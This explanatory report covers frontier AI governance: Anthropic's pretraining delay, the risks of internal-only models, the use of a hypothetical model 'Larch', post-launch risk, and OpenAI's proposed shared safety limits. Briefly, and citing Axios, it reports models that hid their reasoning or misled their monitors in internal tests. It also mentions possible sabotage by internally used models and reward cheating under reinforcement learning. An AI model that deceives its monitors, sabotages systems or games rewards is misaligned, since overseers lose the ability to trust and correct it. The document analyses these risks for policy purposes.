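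On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

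Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. The wait gives testers a chance to find a flaw first.

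Together these measures cover training, internal use and release, and they probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. But in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so its executives can end most of them whenever they choose. Johnson does not report whether the Responsible Scaling Officer or other safety staff asked for the delays, so the delays are better evidence of a cautious chief executive than of a powerful safety team.

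### Can a company simply keep a dangerous model to itself?

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' newest models can be released safely, according to the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

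Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its training delay and said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The two companies have thousands of employees, and the most worried have the most reason to talk to a reporter, so even the article's more than two dozen sources may not be representative.

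Keeping a model internal is attractive because it stops strangers from misusing the model while the company keeps most of its value, for example by using it for research. If Larch's company kept Larch to itself, no criminal could ask it for malware and nobody would follow its medical advice in Swahili.

But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Larch could still delete files, leak secrets or write a hidden flaw into the company's software, and the company would probably give it more access to its systems than any customer would. If engineers used it to build the next model, its mistakes could carry over. Fewer outsiders could notice problems, too. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the July attack.

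Suppose public misuse of Larch has a 1% chance of causing serious harm and internal use has a 0.4% chance. Cancelling the launch removes the first risk. But if the company then gives Larch wider access to its systems to make up for the lost sales, and this doubles the internal risk to 0.8%, more than half of the original combined risk remains. Outsiders may still bear it, as Hugging Face did.

Holding back a model also prevents the people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers from using it to find weaknesses in the systems they protect. Releasing it only to vetted defenders, as with Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, avoids some of this harm, but the company then has to judge whom to trust.

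### What changes after a launch

On the day Larch launches, testers can get malware from it in 1% of attempts. If people make 10,000 such attempts a month, about 100 succeed. A year later, Larch is ten times as popular, and about 1,000 attempts succeed each month. The company hasn't changed the model, so its charter doesn't require another review.

Customers can also change what Larch does without telling the company. A clinic might connect it to patients' records, or a small business might let it send payments. The committee could not have assessed these uses a week before launch because nobody had thought of them yet. Duke's committee likewise could not foresee everything that staff would ask Scout to do.

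OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends risk assessment beyond deployment. The company must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations raise its risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also consider, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But a revised report reopens the release decision only if someone has the power to restrict the model in response.

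OpenAI also looks for dangerous users after a launch. AI agents and human reviewers compare activity across accounts, which can reveal an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. A filter that checks each request separately might miss it. Larch's company could do the same, and require the committee to review Larch again after a serious incident or a tenfold increase in use. But if the company has published the model for anyone to download, monitoring and later restrictions will prevent very little harm.

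### If a rival launches instead

A veto can also fail to prevent harm because other companies have similar models. Suppose criminals' use of Larch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If half of them switched to an equally dangerous rival model, holding Larch back would lower the chance only to 0.5%. If all of them switched to a model whose weaker safeguards made a disaster twice as likely, the veto would raise the chance to 2%. A careful company that falls behind may also lose customers, researchers and influence over how others behave.

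This argument is strongest for harm that any company's model could cause, and much weaker for accidents inside a particular company. If OpenAI had stopped its cyber tests on 27 June, there is no reason to think a rival's model would have attacked Hugging Face instead. A rival's launch also doesn't excuse releasing a model with a flaw that the rival has fixed.

The argument also depends on how much a delay at one company postpones the day when somebody builds a dangerous model. If several companies are at a similar stage, a six-week delay at one of them may make little difference. But the company that waits can use the time to improve its security, which could prevent an accident of its own.

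Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will put pressure on its competitors. Anthropic calls this a "Race to the Top", which Amodei describes as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". It may be working to some extent, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed training within four months of each other. However, OpenAI had its own incident and its own warning about Astra, so it might have done so whatever Anthropic did.

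### Proposals for shared limits

Companies could answer the competition argument by agreeing to stop at the same point. At the end of November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and companies could raise the limits as they became more confident in their safeguards. The first check would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under shared rules, a company that stopped to fix a problem would know that its rivals had to meet the same standard.

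The proposal leaves open the exact limits and how a company would pass a check. It also leaves open who would verify the result, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes. Without outside verification, each company would have to trust its competitors' own reports, and the least honest company would gain the most.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. The measure is precise, but it doesn't show whether a model can plan an attack, so two models with similar perplexity could differ a lot in how dangerous they are. A company might also stay within the limit while making its model more capable through extra reinforcement learning,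 which rewards success at tasks rather than better prediction. That would be unfortunate, because models trained this way can learn to cheat for rewards, one of the problems that worried the employees who spoke to Axios.

Governments could enforce a limit that companies can't enforce on one another. OpenAI has called for governments to support joint action by developers, and Amodei has suggested that Congress let a federal centre decide when a training pause is warranted. Amodei prefers pauses to limits on computing power because a company can end a pause sooner by making its models safer. Some staff are supportive too. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

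Under shared limits, each company would still need its own reviewers to test models and report when one had reached a limit, perhaps days before an announced launch. But the head of responsible AI would no longer have to persuade the other executives to let a rival get ahead.
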